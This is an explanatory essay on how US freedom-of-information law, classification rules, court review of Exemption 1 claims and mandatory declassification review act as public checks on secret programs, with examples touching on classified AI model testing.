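# Freedom of Information and Declassification as Public Checks on Secret Government Programs, Including Classified AI

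## What may a government keep secret, and what may the public ask for?

Freedom of information laws give people a legal right to see government records. Classification limits that right. When an official decides that releasing a piece of information would endanger the country, the official marks it as classified, which restricts it to people with a security clearance. Most democracies have both systems, and the two conflict whenever someone outside government wants to know what a secret program is doing, whether it taps phone calls, flies satellites or tests AI models for military use.

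In the United States, two texts set most of these rules. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, gives anyone a right to federal agency records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified under a president's executive order, currently the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The president alone therefore decides what counts as a secret under Exemption 1. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute, as Lauren Harper points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026).

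Presidents have been rewriting these rules since Truman in 1951. The Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 1 notes that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both kept Obama's 2009 order. In June 2022 the staff of the National Security Council set out to overhaul the rules. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a unit of the National Archives, oversees the classification system, inspects agencies and issues binding directives. According to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), talks on the overhaul were still going in 2024 and produced no new policies. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, still listed modernization of the system among its plans for 2026 in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), with no mention of a new order. Harper's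 essay from September urges Congress to take the subject over from the president. As far as the public record shows, the 2009 order still stands, though a president could replace it at any time without a vote in Congress.

### Who makes a secret

The Obama administration's order has three levels of classification, which differ only in how much harm the classifying official expects from a leak. Information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause damage to the national security", Secret if the expected damage is "serious", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". At every level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. But the document only has to give a concise reason that cites a subject category, so even a cleared reader may never learn what harm the official had in mind. Officials who have significant doubt about whether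 to classify information are supposed to leave it unclassified, and those who doubt the level are supposed to choose the lower one. Neither rule helps outsiders much, and under the order the first creates no rights that a court could enforce.

Only some officials may make this judgment from scratch, which the order calls original classification. They are the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, and officials to whom they delegate the power in writing. For fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), ISOO counted 1,661 delegations in 19 agencies: 694 officials could classify up to Top Secret, 963 up to Secret, and 4 only at Confidential. That is about 30 percent fewer than the 2,362 in fiscal 2011, a record low at the time, according to an ISOO news release preserved in infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd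 Annual Report to the President* (2012). ISOO's inspectors still think the number is too high. At one agency they found four officials with the power who had not made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years.

A drop in the number of original classifiers is weak evidence that there are fewer secrets, though, because people without that authority produce most classified documents. Anyone with a clearance who copies, extracts or summarizes classified information must carry its markings into the new document. This is called derivative classification, and it relies largely on classification guides, in which an agency lists what is secret, at what level, for how long and why.

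Suppose an authorized official decides that an AI model's scores on a test of hacking skill are Secret for ten years, and records that decision in a classification guide. From then on, any analyst, contractor or manager who includes the scores in a slide, report or forwarded message marks it Secret, without having to judge again whether a leak would do serious damage. If a new document draws on several classified sources, it takes the latest declassification date among them.

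In fiscal 2017, the last year for which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) published totals, agencies made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, a ratio of about 840 to one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Many of the derivative decisions will have been trivial, such as replies to emails. ISOO then stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data were so poor, and the present size of the system is therefore unknown.

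With that ratio, a careless guide can do more harm than a careless official. In fiscal 2024 ISOO examined nine guides from the Department of Commerce, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and found eight of them deficient. Two lacked a signature or did not properly name the responsible official. Two did not give a classification level for each item of information, and one did not properly specify when the secrecy should end. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying, or were so vague that users had to make the decision the guide was meant to settle. The sample was small and not random, so I would not treat eight of nine as the rate for the whole government.

 

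The inspectors also reviewed 161 classified documents during five agency visits and found errors in 34 percent of them, or about 55. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. This matters because a reviewer who later wants to release the document has to know whose secrets are in it. ISOO's inspectors also check for overclassification, but the report doesn't include a count of documents that should have carried a lower marking or none.

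### What an official may classify, and what is off limits

Expected damage is not enough. The Obama administration's order also requires that the information belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control, and that it pertain to one of eight subjects in section 1.4. None of the eight mentions AI. Several would cover it all the same:

- Military plans, weapons systems or operations (category a): a model that picks targets or steers drones.
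- Intelligence activities, sources, methods and cryptology (c): a model that sorts intercepted messages.
- Scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security (e), which is the loosest of the eight and could take in most government AI research with a defense purpose.
- Vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures or projects relating to national security (g): what a model can do, and how it fails.
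- Development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction (h): a test of whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent.

Category (b), foreign government information, also matters if an allied government shares its own test results in confidence, because officials must presume that leaking such information does damage. The other two categories are foreign relations and the safeguarding of nuclear materials.

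Courts have read the list fairly broadly. The Department of Justice guide quotes an appeals court's remark that "pertains is not a very demanding verb". In the guide's examples, one judge let the FBI withhold the vendor and price of a tool for breaking into phones, and another let the National Security Agency (NSA) withhold mathematical principles and techniques in one of its treatises. The same reasoning could apply to the supplier of a military AI model or to a method for training one.

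President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The results will determine which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers are asked to give the government early access to those models. The review is voluntary (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026), and the threshold that triggers it may well stay secret. However, except for nuclear weapons data, the government cannot classify what a developer learns from testing its own model for its own purposes unless the government commissioned the work or controls the information.

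Section 1.7 of the Obama administration's order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error; to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency; to restrain competition; or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. Officials also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

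The ban's weak point is the phrase "in order to", which makes a violation depend on the official's motive. If a page reveals both a blunder and a real military capability, an official who classifies it to protect the capability has broken no rule, even if this also hides the blunder. Outsiders would need to know what is on the page to prove a bad motive, so enforcement falls mostly to insiders. People with authorized access may challenge a classification, and the order protects them from retribution for doing so. The director of ISOO may also require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order, though the agency can appeal to the president.

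Two further provisions of section 1.7 work against a requester. An agency may classify a record after someone has asked for it, if the agency has never officially released the record and a senior official takes part in the decision on each document. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that meets the test for damage.

### How a FOIA request works

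Anyone may file a FOIA request, including foreigners, newspapers and companies, but intelligence agencies may not release records under FOIA to foreign governments or their representatives. Requesters need not give a reason, but they must describe the records well enough for agency staff to find them. The statute covers the executive branch, including the military, the CIA and the NSA. It does not cover Congress, the federal courts or the president's closest advisers, and so it does not cover the National Security Council.

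FOIA does not cover private companies either, so nobody can use it to demand files from an AI developer. But a test report that the developer sends to an agency generally becomes an agency record, and a requester can ask the agency for it. Even if nothing in the report is classified, the agency may withhold it under another exemption, for trade secrets and confidential business information.

The agency has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply, and can take 10 more in what the statute calls "unusual circumstances". The deadline covers only this decision, so the documents may arrive much later. The agency can release the records, black out parts of them, or withhold them entirely and name the exemption. If the existence of the records is itself classified, the agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any, which lawyers call a Glomar response.

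A requester who gets a refusal has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency. In practice, the appeal usually goes to an appeals office, which has another 20 working days to decide. Congress set up an ombudsman, the Office of Government Information Services, to help settle disputes. It also reviews how agencies handle FOIA and looks for ways to improve the whole system, according to its *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

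The requester can sue in a federal district court after a failed appeal, or without appealing if the agency misses its deadline. The agency must then justify what it withheld, and the judge may read the disputed records in private. For classified records, the judge can test whether the information meets the terms of Exemption 1. According to the Department of Justice guide, it must be "in fact properly classified", and it is not enough that an official could have classified it.

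Agencies can keep much of their information secret without classifying it. They label material "controlled unclassified information" when a law, regulation or policy requires them to safeguard it, as with personal data or business secrets. Currently, the label alone does not justify refusing a FOIA request, and the agency must still find an exemption that applies. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, published in June 2026, describes a Pentagon proposal for legislation that would let the defense secretary withhold such information in its own records. If Congress agreed, the secretary could withhold records that don't meet even the standard for Confidential.

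### Four ways out

Information about a classified program can lawfully reach the public by four routes, of which FOIA is the best known. The others are mandatory declassification review, in which an agency must re-examine a specific classified record when a member of the public asks; automatic declassification, which declassifies historically valuable records at 25 years unless an exemption applies; and the statistics that agencies publish about their secret work. The panel in the table is the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), a body of officials from several agencies.

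| Route | Who starts it | Who decides | Can a court review the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA request | Anyone | The agency, first on the request and then on appeal | Yes, in a federal district court |
| Mandatory declassification review | A requester who can identify the document; at intelligence agencies, only US citizens and permanent residents | The agency, then ISCAP on appeal | No |
| Automatic declassification | Nobody: the record's age triggers it | Agency heads propose exemptions, and ISCAP can reject them | Not directly, though a requester can ask for the same record under FOIA and sue |
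| Published statistics | Congress by statute, or an agency by choice | The agency that compiles the figures, within whatever the statute requires | Generally no |

Staffing gives a rough idea of where the government puts its effort. ISOO reports that in fiscal 2024 the government had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees whose main duty was declassification. Of these, 539 worked on FOIA requests, 390 on automatic declassification and 97 on mandatory review.

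Those figures are an example of the fourth route, and they are getting old. ISOO (2025) publicly released its fiscal 2024 report on September 18, 2025, almost a year after that fiscal year ended. It appears not to have released a fiscal 2025 report by the first week of October 2026.

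## Can a court order the release of classified records?

Yes, but judges seldom do it. Since 1974, a federal judge hearing a FOIA suit has been able to read a classified record, decide that it is improperly classified, and order the agency to release it. In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) collected 106 decisions on Exemption 1 from 2010 onward and found only five in which the judge rejected the agency's claim of secrecy. Judges read the disputed records in a small share of these cases and otherwise relied on what the agency told them.

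### How Congress gave judges the power

When Congress passed FOIA in 1966, it instructed judges to review refusals *de novo*, which means deciding the question afresh instead of asking whether the agency's answer was reasonable. Judges usually defer to federal agencies on questions of fact and discretion, and they continued to defer when an agency cited national security. In 1969 a federal court in California ruled against a historian who wanted the Army's file on Operation Keelhaul, the forced return of displaced Soviet citizens after the Second World War. The judge asked only whether the classification was "clearly arbitrary and unsupportable", and an appeals court agreed that such decisions belonged to the executive.

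In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court left judges almost no power to review classification decisions. Members of Congress had asked for a report on nuclear weapons testing in Alaska. The justices reasoned that Congress had chosen to follow the executive branch's decisions about secrecy when it tied Exemption 1 to the president's executive order. An agency therefore only had to file an affidavit (a sworn statement) that it had classified the record under that order. A judge could not ask whether the classification made sense, or read the record in camera (in private) to find out.

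Congress reversed the ruling the next year, soon after Watergate, by passing amendments over President Ford's veto. Under the 1974 amendments, judges must decide afresh whether an agency properly withheld a record, classified or not, and they may read any disputed record in private. Exemption 1 covers only information that officials classified in line with both the procedures and the substance of the president's executive order on classification. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

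Ford still got part of what he wanted. While a committee was reconciling the House and Senate versions of the bill, he had asked for a presumption that every classification was proper, so that a judge could overturn only an arbitrary one. The committee refused and left the burden of proof on the government, but it wrote in its report that it expected judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's affidavit about a record's classified status. Perlin cites scholars who think the committee added this only to head off the veto. Judges have quoted the phrase ever since, although it appears in the report and not in the bill.

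The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears a large share of these cases and worked out the compromise that still governs most of them. In *Ray v. Turner* (1978), it held that a judge may read classified records even when nothing suggests bad faith by the agency, but must first give the agency's affidavit substantial weight. Two years later, in *Halperin v. CIA*, it told judges not to inquire in detail into whether they agree with an agency whose reasons are plausible. The Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, went further and concluded that Congress had never intended "a true de novo review of classified documents", according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004).

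### What the agency has to show

Courts decide nearly all FOIA suits by summary judgment, a ruling based on written submissions without a trial. For classified records, the main submission is an affidavit, now usually called a declaration, from an official with classification authority. The official must swear that the information meets the executive order's conditions for classification. The parties usually dispute only one of those conditions, the expected damage to national security.

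A requester has to argue for release without having seen the records. To make this a little fairer, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) that an agency must give the requester and the judge an index that describes each withheld record and names the exemption claimed for it. Almost every FOIA suit now involves a Vaughn index. Margaret Kwoka, a legal scholar quoted by Perlin, thinks the indexes have partly backfired because agencies fill them with stock phrases and the parties then argue about whether the index is detailed enough instead of whether the record should be secret. In her view, judges also treat the index as a reason to refuse discovery, the stage at which the parties to an ordinary lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses.

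The agency may also file a second, classified declaration that only the judge reads. The agency is supposed to put as much as it can on the public record first, but the requester's lawyers generally have no right to take part in the private stage. A security clearance does not entitle a requester to the records, because Exemption 1 depends on what is in the record and not on who is asking. For that reason, a government employee with a current Top Secret clearance lost his suit in 1990 for classified records about himself.

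A judge will rule for the agency based solely on an official's declaration if it explains the withholding in specific detail, the information logically fits the exemption, and nothing in the case contradicts the agency or suggests bad faith. The D.C. Circuit summarizes this test as whether the justification appears "logical" or "plausible". Judges accept that any prediction of damage is partly speculative. According to the Department of Justice's current guide to Exemption 1, the D.C. Circuit declined in 2021 to require the CIA to show that disclosure would do harm in every plausible circumstance.

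In the earlier example of the AI model's hacking scores, an official who writes that the scores concern "capabilities of systems relating to national security" has only paraphrased the executive order. If the official adds that the scores show which kinds of network the model fails to break into, and that a foreign government could move its secrets onto such networks, the judge has a specific claim of harm to evaluate. Judges say they require that much detail, but they often accept less.

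A judge who is not satisfied with an agency's declaration can ask for a better one, read a sample of the records, or read all of them. Appeals judges have not encouraged reading the records. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit praised a trial judge for limiting the number of documents he examined, saying this made a leak less likely and any leak easier to trace. Practice still varies from judge to judge. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a running digest of FOIA cases, includes two examples. In February 2026 a judge in Washington declined to look at CIA records about a woman's service with the agency, which her daughter had requested, although two of the records were more than 50 years old. In March a judge in western New York refused to withdraw his order that the CIA submit material for private review, in a case where the agency would neither confirm nor deny having a particular FBI form.

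Two other duties of agencies do little to help people who request classified records. First, an agency must release the parts of a record that can be separated from the exempt parts, but judges presume that it has done so. In *Slaughter v. Department of the Air Force*, decided in March 2026, the judge agreed with the requester that the Air Force had not properly described which parts of a withheld video were exempt. He still ruled for the Air Force on the video because D.C. Circuit precedent bound him to the presumption. Second, since 2016 Congress has allowed an agency to withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. This adds little for classified records, because an official must already have expected damage to national security to classify them. It helps requesters more when agencies withhold internal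 deliberations under Exemption 5, where judges now reject stock predictions that disclosure would discourage candor.

Requesters sometimes argue that records should be released because the information in them is already public. Press reports and leaks don't count as public disclosure for this purpose, however detailed they are. Under a test that the D.C. Circuit set in 1990, the requested information must be as specific as what the government has already released, must match it, and must have become public through an official and documented disclosure. One court let the CIA withhold 180,000 pages about Guatemala even though the agency had cleared books and articles for publication and former CIA officials had written their own books.

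### The argument from harmless pieces

Government lawyers also argue that a fact that looks harmless may be dangerous in the hands of a foreign intelligence service that already has related facts. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and outsiders find it very hard to answer. It fits the rule, mentioned above, that officials may classify a compilation of individually harmless facts.

The theory that unclassified information can become sensitive when compiled is sometimes persuasive. In the early 1980s a requester asked for the Army's readiness ratings for all its major combat units. Each rating was unclassified on its own, but the Army had classified the full set. A trial judge ordered almost immediate disclosure. The D.C. Circuit halted the order and in 1982 upheld the Army, which seems right, because a complete table of the units short of people or equipment would help an enemy more than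 any single rating. The danger is harder to see in a 2017 case, in which a judge let the Department of Justice withhold printouts from Westlaw, a database of court decisions open to any subscriber. The judge accepted that the printouts together could reveal security information that was not evident from each one alone, presumably because they would show which legal questions government lawyers had been researching.

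The mosaic theory has no obvious limit, since almost any fact could be part of a larger picture. In 2002 the Third Circuit reasoned that judges should not decide whether an isolated fact is sensitive because they cannot see the whole mosaic. But an official who claims there is a larger picture can describe it to the judge in a classified declaration, and the judge can reject the claim if the official doesn't. Perlin objects that, in practice, the theory gives judges one more reason not to ask for that description.

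### Exemption 3, the second lock

A requester who defeats Exemption 1 may still get nothing, because agencies usually claim a second exemption for the same records. Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute protects. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), updated in July, is the official list of the statutes that courts have accepted.

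The most important of these for intelligence records is the National Security Act of 1947, which protects "intelligence sources and methods". The Supreme Court confirmed in *CIA v. Sims* (1985) that the CIA can use it under Exemption 3 to withhold information about its sources. The agency must show only that the information relates to a source or method, not that it was properly classified or that disclosure would do damage. The statute also covers unclassified material, such as markings that show how widely officials may share a document. The 2016 foreseeable-harm rule doesn't apply where the law prohibits disclosure, and at least one judge in Washington has read that year's amendments as also removing the duty to release separable parts of a record under Exemption 3.

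*Sims* undid a disclosure order in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA*. The requester sued in 1979, and after reading the CIA's private affidavits, the trial judge ordered the agency to disclose some of the classified information. After the Supreme Court decided *Sims*, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 1986 for reconsideration. The trial judge then found most of the information protected but kept his order in place for the rest. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit reversed the remaining part of the order, relying only on Exemption 3, so it did not have to decide whether the CIA had classified the information properly.

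The CIA Act of 1949 also protects the names, titles and functions of CIA staff. In March 2026, in a suit for records about how the CIA investigates misconduct by its personnel, a judge held that a later amendment to the act applied retroactively and let the agency broadly protect its internal operations. The public would need such records to judge whether the agency polices itself.

### How often requesters win

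Two studies have counted results under Exemption 1. *[Dis-]Informing the People's Discretion* (Mart and Ginsburg, 2014) examined cases in the District of Columbia's federal courts from 1974 to 2012. Perlin reports its finding that requesters won in full or in part in 6 of 163 trial court decisions, or 3.7 percent. Legal scholar Paul Verkuil found that judges upheld agencies in about 90 percent of all FOIA cases, and leaving out the Exemption 1 cases lowered his figure by only one point. David Zaring, a law professor whom Perlin also cites, put the rate for challenges to agency decisions in general at roughly 60 to 70 percent.

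Perlin wanted to know whether it matters how well the agency explains itself. She collected every decision she could find from outside the D.C. Circuit since the Obama administration's order, plus a random sample from within the circuit. She then scored the government's declarations from 0 (boilerplate) to 3 (concrete harms and how disclosure would cause them). To limit bias, she scored the declarations without looking at the outcomes, gave the government the benefit of the doubt, and had ten Yale students score some of them as a check.

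| Quality of the agency's declaration | Decisions | Judge upheld the secrecy | Judge asked for more or left the matter open | Judge struck the secrecy down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |

Agencies with clearly inadequate declarations still won about three times in four. Perlin found no statistically significant relationship between the quality of the declaration and the result, and concluded that most judges simply approve what the government files. The high win rate is a solid finding, though a limited one. The lack of a significant relationship is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the lowest group had only 21 decisions and the highest had 41. The gap of nine percentage points between them could easily be chance, but a study of this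 size would also be likely to miss a real gap. Her scores are also partly a matter of judgment, and she counted several decisions from the same lawsuit separately.

Requesters' low win rate doesn't by itself prove that judges are too lenient, since agencies might be right most of the time. Perlin accepts this and says that her complaint is about the procedure. Still, Exemption 1 cases come nowhere near the roughly even split predicted by a well-known argument, which holds that parties settle the clear cases and litigate only the close ones. One reason is that a requester wants one set of records and cannot win damages, while an agency expects to be back in court and cares about the precedent. Agencies also seem to abandon few weak claims early. Perlin estimates that on internal appeal the NSA gives way on about 0.2 percent of its Exemption 1 refusals and the CIA on about 0.7 percent, though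 her method counts a refusal as upheld whenever the requester gave up.

Requesters who win in the trial court often still don't get the records. The Department of Justice's *History of Exemption 1 Disclosure Orders* (1995) lists 18 cases since 1979 in which a judge or magistrate ruled against an agency's classification claim. Only about seven seem to have ended with the release of something the agency had withheld, and in one of those the documents had already appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, or come out by mistake. Appeals courts reversed many of the others. In *Donovan v. FBI*, the requester won on appeal in 1986, then withdrew his request for the classified records in return for the government's promise not to ask the Supreme Court to wipe out the ruling.

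In *Weatherhead v. United States*, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ordered the government to release a letter from the British Home Office to the Department of Justice. Officials had classified the letter only after the request for it arrived, and the court refused by two votes to one to defer to the State Department. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal. The requester then revealed that he already had a letter from a British consul on the same subject, the British dropped their objection, and the government released the Home Office letter. Because there was nothing left to appeal, the government persuaded the Supreme Court to nullify the Ninth Circuit's ruling, so it no longer stands as precedent.

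Some of the clearest victories for requesters involve plain mistakes by the agency. Deirdre McKiernan Hetzler sued the FBI without a lawyer for records about her late father. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Orders FBI to Release Withheld Information*, the judge read the records in private and found that the FBI was withholding, as classified, text that was unclassified or had already been declassified, which no public declaration would have revealed.

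Win rates don't reflect the records that agencies often release while a suit is going on. Perlin left out cases in which the government voluntarily released more records, and nobody seems to have counted them. In one suit, The Washington Post sought about 2,000 documents, some 14,000 pages, on the failed attempt in April 1980 to rescue American hostages in Iran. Because of the volume, the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who reviews material on a judge's behalf, to go through the classified records, a step the Department of Justice later called "unprecedented." Seven years into the litigation, he examined a representative sample and raised doubts about several withholdings. The Defense Department agreed to reconsider and released numerous documents, one of which contained the text of an Associated Press news report. A judge relying on the department's declarations and Vaughn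 index could not have known that it was withholding a published news story.

### Three rulings from 2025 and 2026

Recent decisions suggest that the outcome still depends a good deal on how much explanation the judge expects from the agency. On August 27, 2025, the CIA won outright against the James Madison Project, a nonprofit that works on government secrecy. The group had requested the agency's January 2022 assessment of Havana syndrome, the unexplained illnesses reported by American diplomats and intelligence officers, and the intelligence behind it. The Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *James Madison Project v. CIA* (2025), details the reasoning. The CIA found three documents that answered the request for the assessment, released two in part and withheld the third completely. It admitted having at least one record of the underlying intelligence but would not say how many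 it had or list them.

Lawyers call this a "no number, no list" response, and the D.C. Circuit permits it only in unusual circumstances. The CIA argued that a small number of documents might reveal a gap in its collection and that a large number might reveal the opposite. Judge Carl Nichols had some sympathy with the complaint that the CIA's public explanation was vague, and he suggested that the agency file a classified declaration. After it did, he ruled for the CIA on everything, relying partly on that declaration, which the group cannot read or dispute.

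A week later, Christopher Cooper, another judge in the same courthouse, was less satisfied. The Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability had sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, for records about their purchases of Americans' private data. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), he upheld the secrecy of several records that the agency had described to him, including minutes of a legal working group on the use of commercial data. But for two other paragraphs and an 11-page email chain about a briefing to Congress, the agency had used the same stock language about sources and methods without describing the contents. "Deference is not equivalent to acquiescence", the judge wrote, quoting an earlier case, and he refused to rule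 for the agency on those pages.

He also noticed that a letter from Senator Ron Wyden might contain the FBI's own interpretation of Section 702, the law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad through American communications companies. If so, the FBI might be hiding "secret law", an interpretation that it applies to the public without telling anyone. But he did not order the release of the letter or the pages with the stock language. He denied the requester's motion and told the government to file a better explanation of the doubtful redactions.

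An agency that fails to justify withholding records can succeed later with a fuller explanation, as a suit against the Commerce Department shows. The department keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that American companies may not supply without a license. According to Husch Blackwell's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), the law firm asked in September 2023 for the final proposals that led officials to add a Chinese chipmaker, Yangtze Memory Technologies, and its Japanese subsidiary to the list. In October 2025 Judge John Bates refused to rule for the department because it had offered little more than a "mere recitation of damage", according to WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls. The department then argued in more detail that the proposals would reveal the capabilities and targets of foreign intelligence collection and the priorities of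 export enforcement. On April 7, 2026, Bates accepted this argument. He also found the proposals exempt under Exemption 3, because the export control statute has its own secrecy provision, and the firm got none of them.

Judges are sometimes less patient with agencies when nothing is classified. In February 2026, a judge in Washington ordered the highway safety agency to release drafts and discussions about distracted driving. She saw no point in giving it another chance because it had already had "two bites at the apple". In Exemption 1 cases, an agency that files a bad declaration usually just has to spend some time rewriting it, so it risks relatively little by filing boilerplate first and seeing whether the judge objects.

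### Should judges defer?

Part of the case for deference is constitutional. The president is commander in chief, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that his power to classify information flows from that role and doesn't depend on Congress. Perlin replies that in a FOIA case the president still writes the criteria for secrecy, and the judge only checks whether officials followed them. She adds that Congress has asked for this review more than once, and that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. That principle goes back to the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

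Defenders of deference cite the committee's phrase "substantial weight" to argue that Congress wanted judges to review classification afresh in form but respect the experts' judgment in practice. That is a fair reading of the committee's sentence taken alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the committee's refusal to give Ford the presumption he asked for. It also fits poorly with the Senate's report on the bill, which urged judges to look past the "Secret" stamp to the reason for it.

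The better argument for deferring to officials is their expertise. An intelligence officer may know that a supplier's name would lead a foreign intelligence service to an agent, which a judge who sees only one file can't know. Courts have even disregarded former insiders on this ground, including a retired admiral and an ambassador who had written some of the disputed records himself. But officials are held responsible for leaks and hardly ever for unnecessary secrets, so even conscientious ones lean toward caution. Some secrecy claims can also be judged without special expertise, such as the claim that an Associated Press report was a military secret.

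A judge can't tell from widespread overclassification which of the documents in front of him are overclassified, which is a good reason to read some of them. A busy judge can't realistically read 14,000 pages, but he can read a sample, and in the Washington Post's case a sample was enough to make the Defense Department reconsider.

A wrongly ordered release cannot be undone, whereas a requester who wrongly loses can try again in a few years. In *Powell v. Department of Justice* (1985), a trial judge in California ordered the disclosure of classified records that the agency's affidavits had not covered. The judge, the Ninth Circuit and Justice Rehnquist of the Supreme Court all declined to suspend the order, so the department had to release the records before any appeals court could consider whether the order was correct.

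*Powell* looks exceptional, though, and appeals courts can suspend an order while they consider it, as the D.C. Circuit did with the Army's readiness ratings. The argument also applies only to the last step, ordering release. If a judge demands a more specific declaration, the agency still chooses what to write in it, and a record the judge reads in chambers stays secret unless someone in the courthouse leaks it. Wrongful secrecy can also be irreversible, because if the public learns what a program did only after the program has ended, it is too late to object.

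Requesters may face judges who defer to agencies without getting the protection that usually comes with deference. An article whose abstract appears on the blog of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues that they would be better off if Congress had openly told judges to defer. In ordinary suits against agencies, where deference is the rule, the agency has to defend the reasons it gave at the time of its decision. Because judges nominally decide FOIA cases afresh, they let agencies claim exemptions in court that the agencies didn't mention when they denied the request. A requester can therefore spend a year or two disputing one ground for secrecy and then find that the agency has added another.

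## What does a request for declassification review achieve?

Mandatory declassification review lets a member of the public challenge a document's classification without going to court. If the agency refuses to release the document, or never answers, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose members read the document and decide independently whether it still needs protection. In its first two decades, the panel released more text from about three in four of the documents it reviewed. But it reviews so few documents that requesters often wait more than ten years.

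### From the agency to the panel

The requester writes to the agency that originated the information or is now responsible for it, and has to identify the document precisely enough for staff to find it. A FOIA request can cover every record on a subject, but a request for review mainly suits someone who already knows that a particular document exists, perhaps because a historian has cited it or the agency has released a redacted copy.

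The agency has a year to make its first decision. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency, which then has 180 days to reply. After a second refusal, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). If the agency misses either deadline, the requester can go to ISCAP directly.

The panel's bylaws allow 60 days to file an appeal, according to *Appeals of agency decisions denying declassification under mandatory review provisions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The 60 days start when the agency issues its final refusal or misses a deadline. The agency's missed deadline is easy to overlook because the requester receives no notice of it. In December 2023, the panel rejected a late appeal one day after receiving it, and the agency's reference number suggests the case dated from 2018 (ISCAP, 2023).

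The panel won't take an appeal while a lawsuit over the same information is pending, or if a court or the panel itself has reviewed access to the information in the past two years. It also won't hear disputes that belong to prepublication review, in which an agency checks the manuscripts of people who have signed secrecy agreements.

The panel has six regular members, who represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the national security advisor. The CIA's director may add a temporary voting member when the information comes from the CIA. Besides deciding appeals, ISCAP approves agencies' exemptions from the 25-year rule. ISOO's director is the panel's executive secretary, and ISOO's staff prepare the files and ballots for its monthly meetings.

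The panel can uphold the agency, overrule it in whole or in part, or send the case back. It needs a majority of the members present to overrule. When all six regular members are present, four must vote for release, so a tie keeps the document secret and an abstention has the same effect as a vote for secrecy. If a CIA member joins them, four of the seven votes are still enough, and the CIA can't block a release on its own.

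Only the president can overturn the panel's decisions. The head of the losing agency has 60 days to petition the president through the national security advisor, and the information stays classified in the meantime. For example, ISOO's *9/11 Commission Records Declassified by the ISCAP* (2021) reports that the panel ruled in November 2020 on an appeal for 26 documents from the 9/11 Commission, which were declassified in January 2021, after the 60 days had run out.

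### Panel or judge

A judge in a FOIA suit decides whether the agency's explanation is plausible, usually without reading the document. ISCAP's members read the document and decide whether the information still needs protection. They come from the departments that run the military, the embassies and the intelligence agencies, so it is hard to object that they lack the expertise to question an intelligence officer's judgment.

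Aftergood (2009), in *Declass Panel Helps Overcome Reflexive Secrecy*, noted that the panel had ordered declassification in most of the documents it reviewed, each time overruling one of its own member agencies. He blamed the poor quality of routine classification and saw a case for letting people outside the originating agency declassify documents.

An early example comes from Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a private research institute. In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent President Johnson a memo about the emergency authorization of nuclear weapons use. Defense agencies refused to release the memo's substance, but in 1998 the panel voted to release the whole memo.

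A requester who loses before the panel, however, can't ask a judge to review its decision. The requester can still file a FOIA request for the same document and sue if the agency denies it, but the agency will presumably tell the judge that officials from several other departments agreed the document should stay classified.

Declassification review works best for someone who can name one old document, can't afford a lawyer and can wait. It also allows two appeals without going to court, where FOIA allows one. FOIA is better for people who don't know which records exist, who also want unclassified records, or who need an answer while the subject is still in the news. They can sue if the agency hasn't responded within 20 working days, whereas a requester under declassification review must wait a year before going to the appeals panel.

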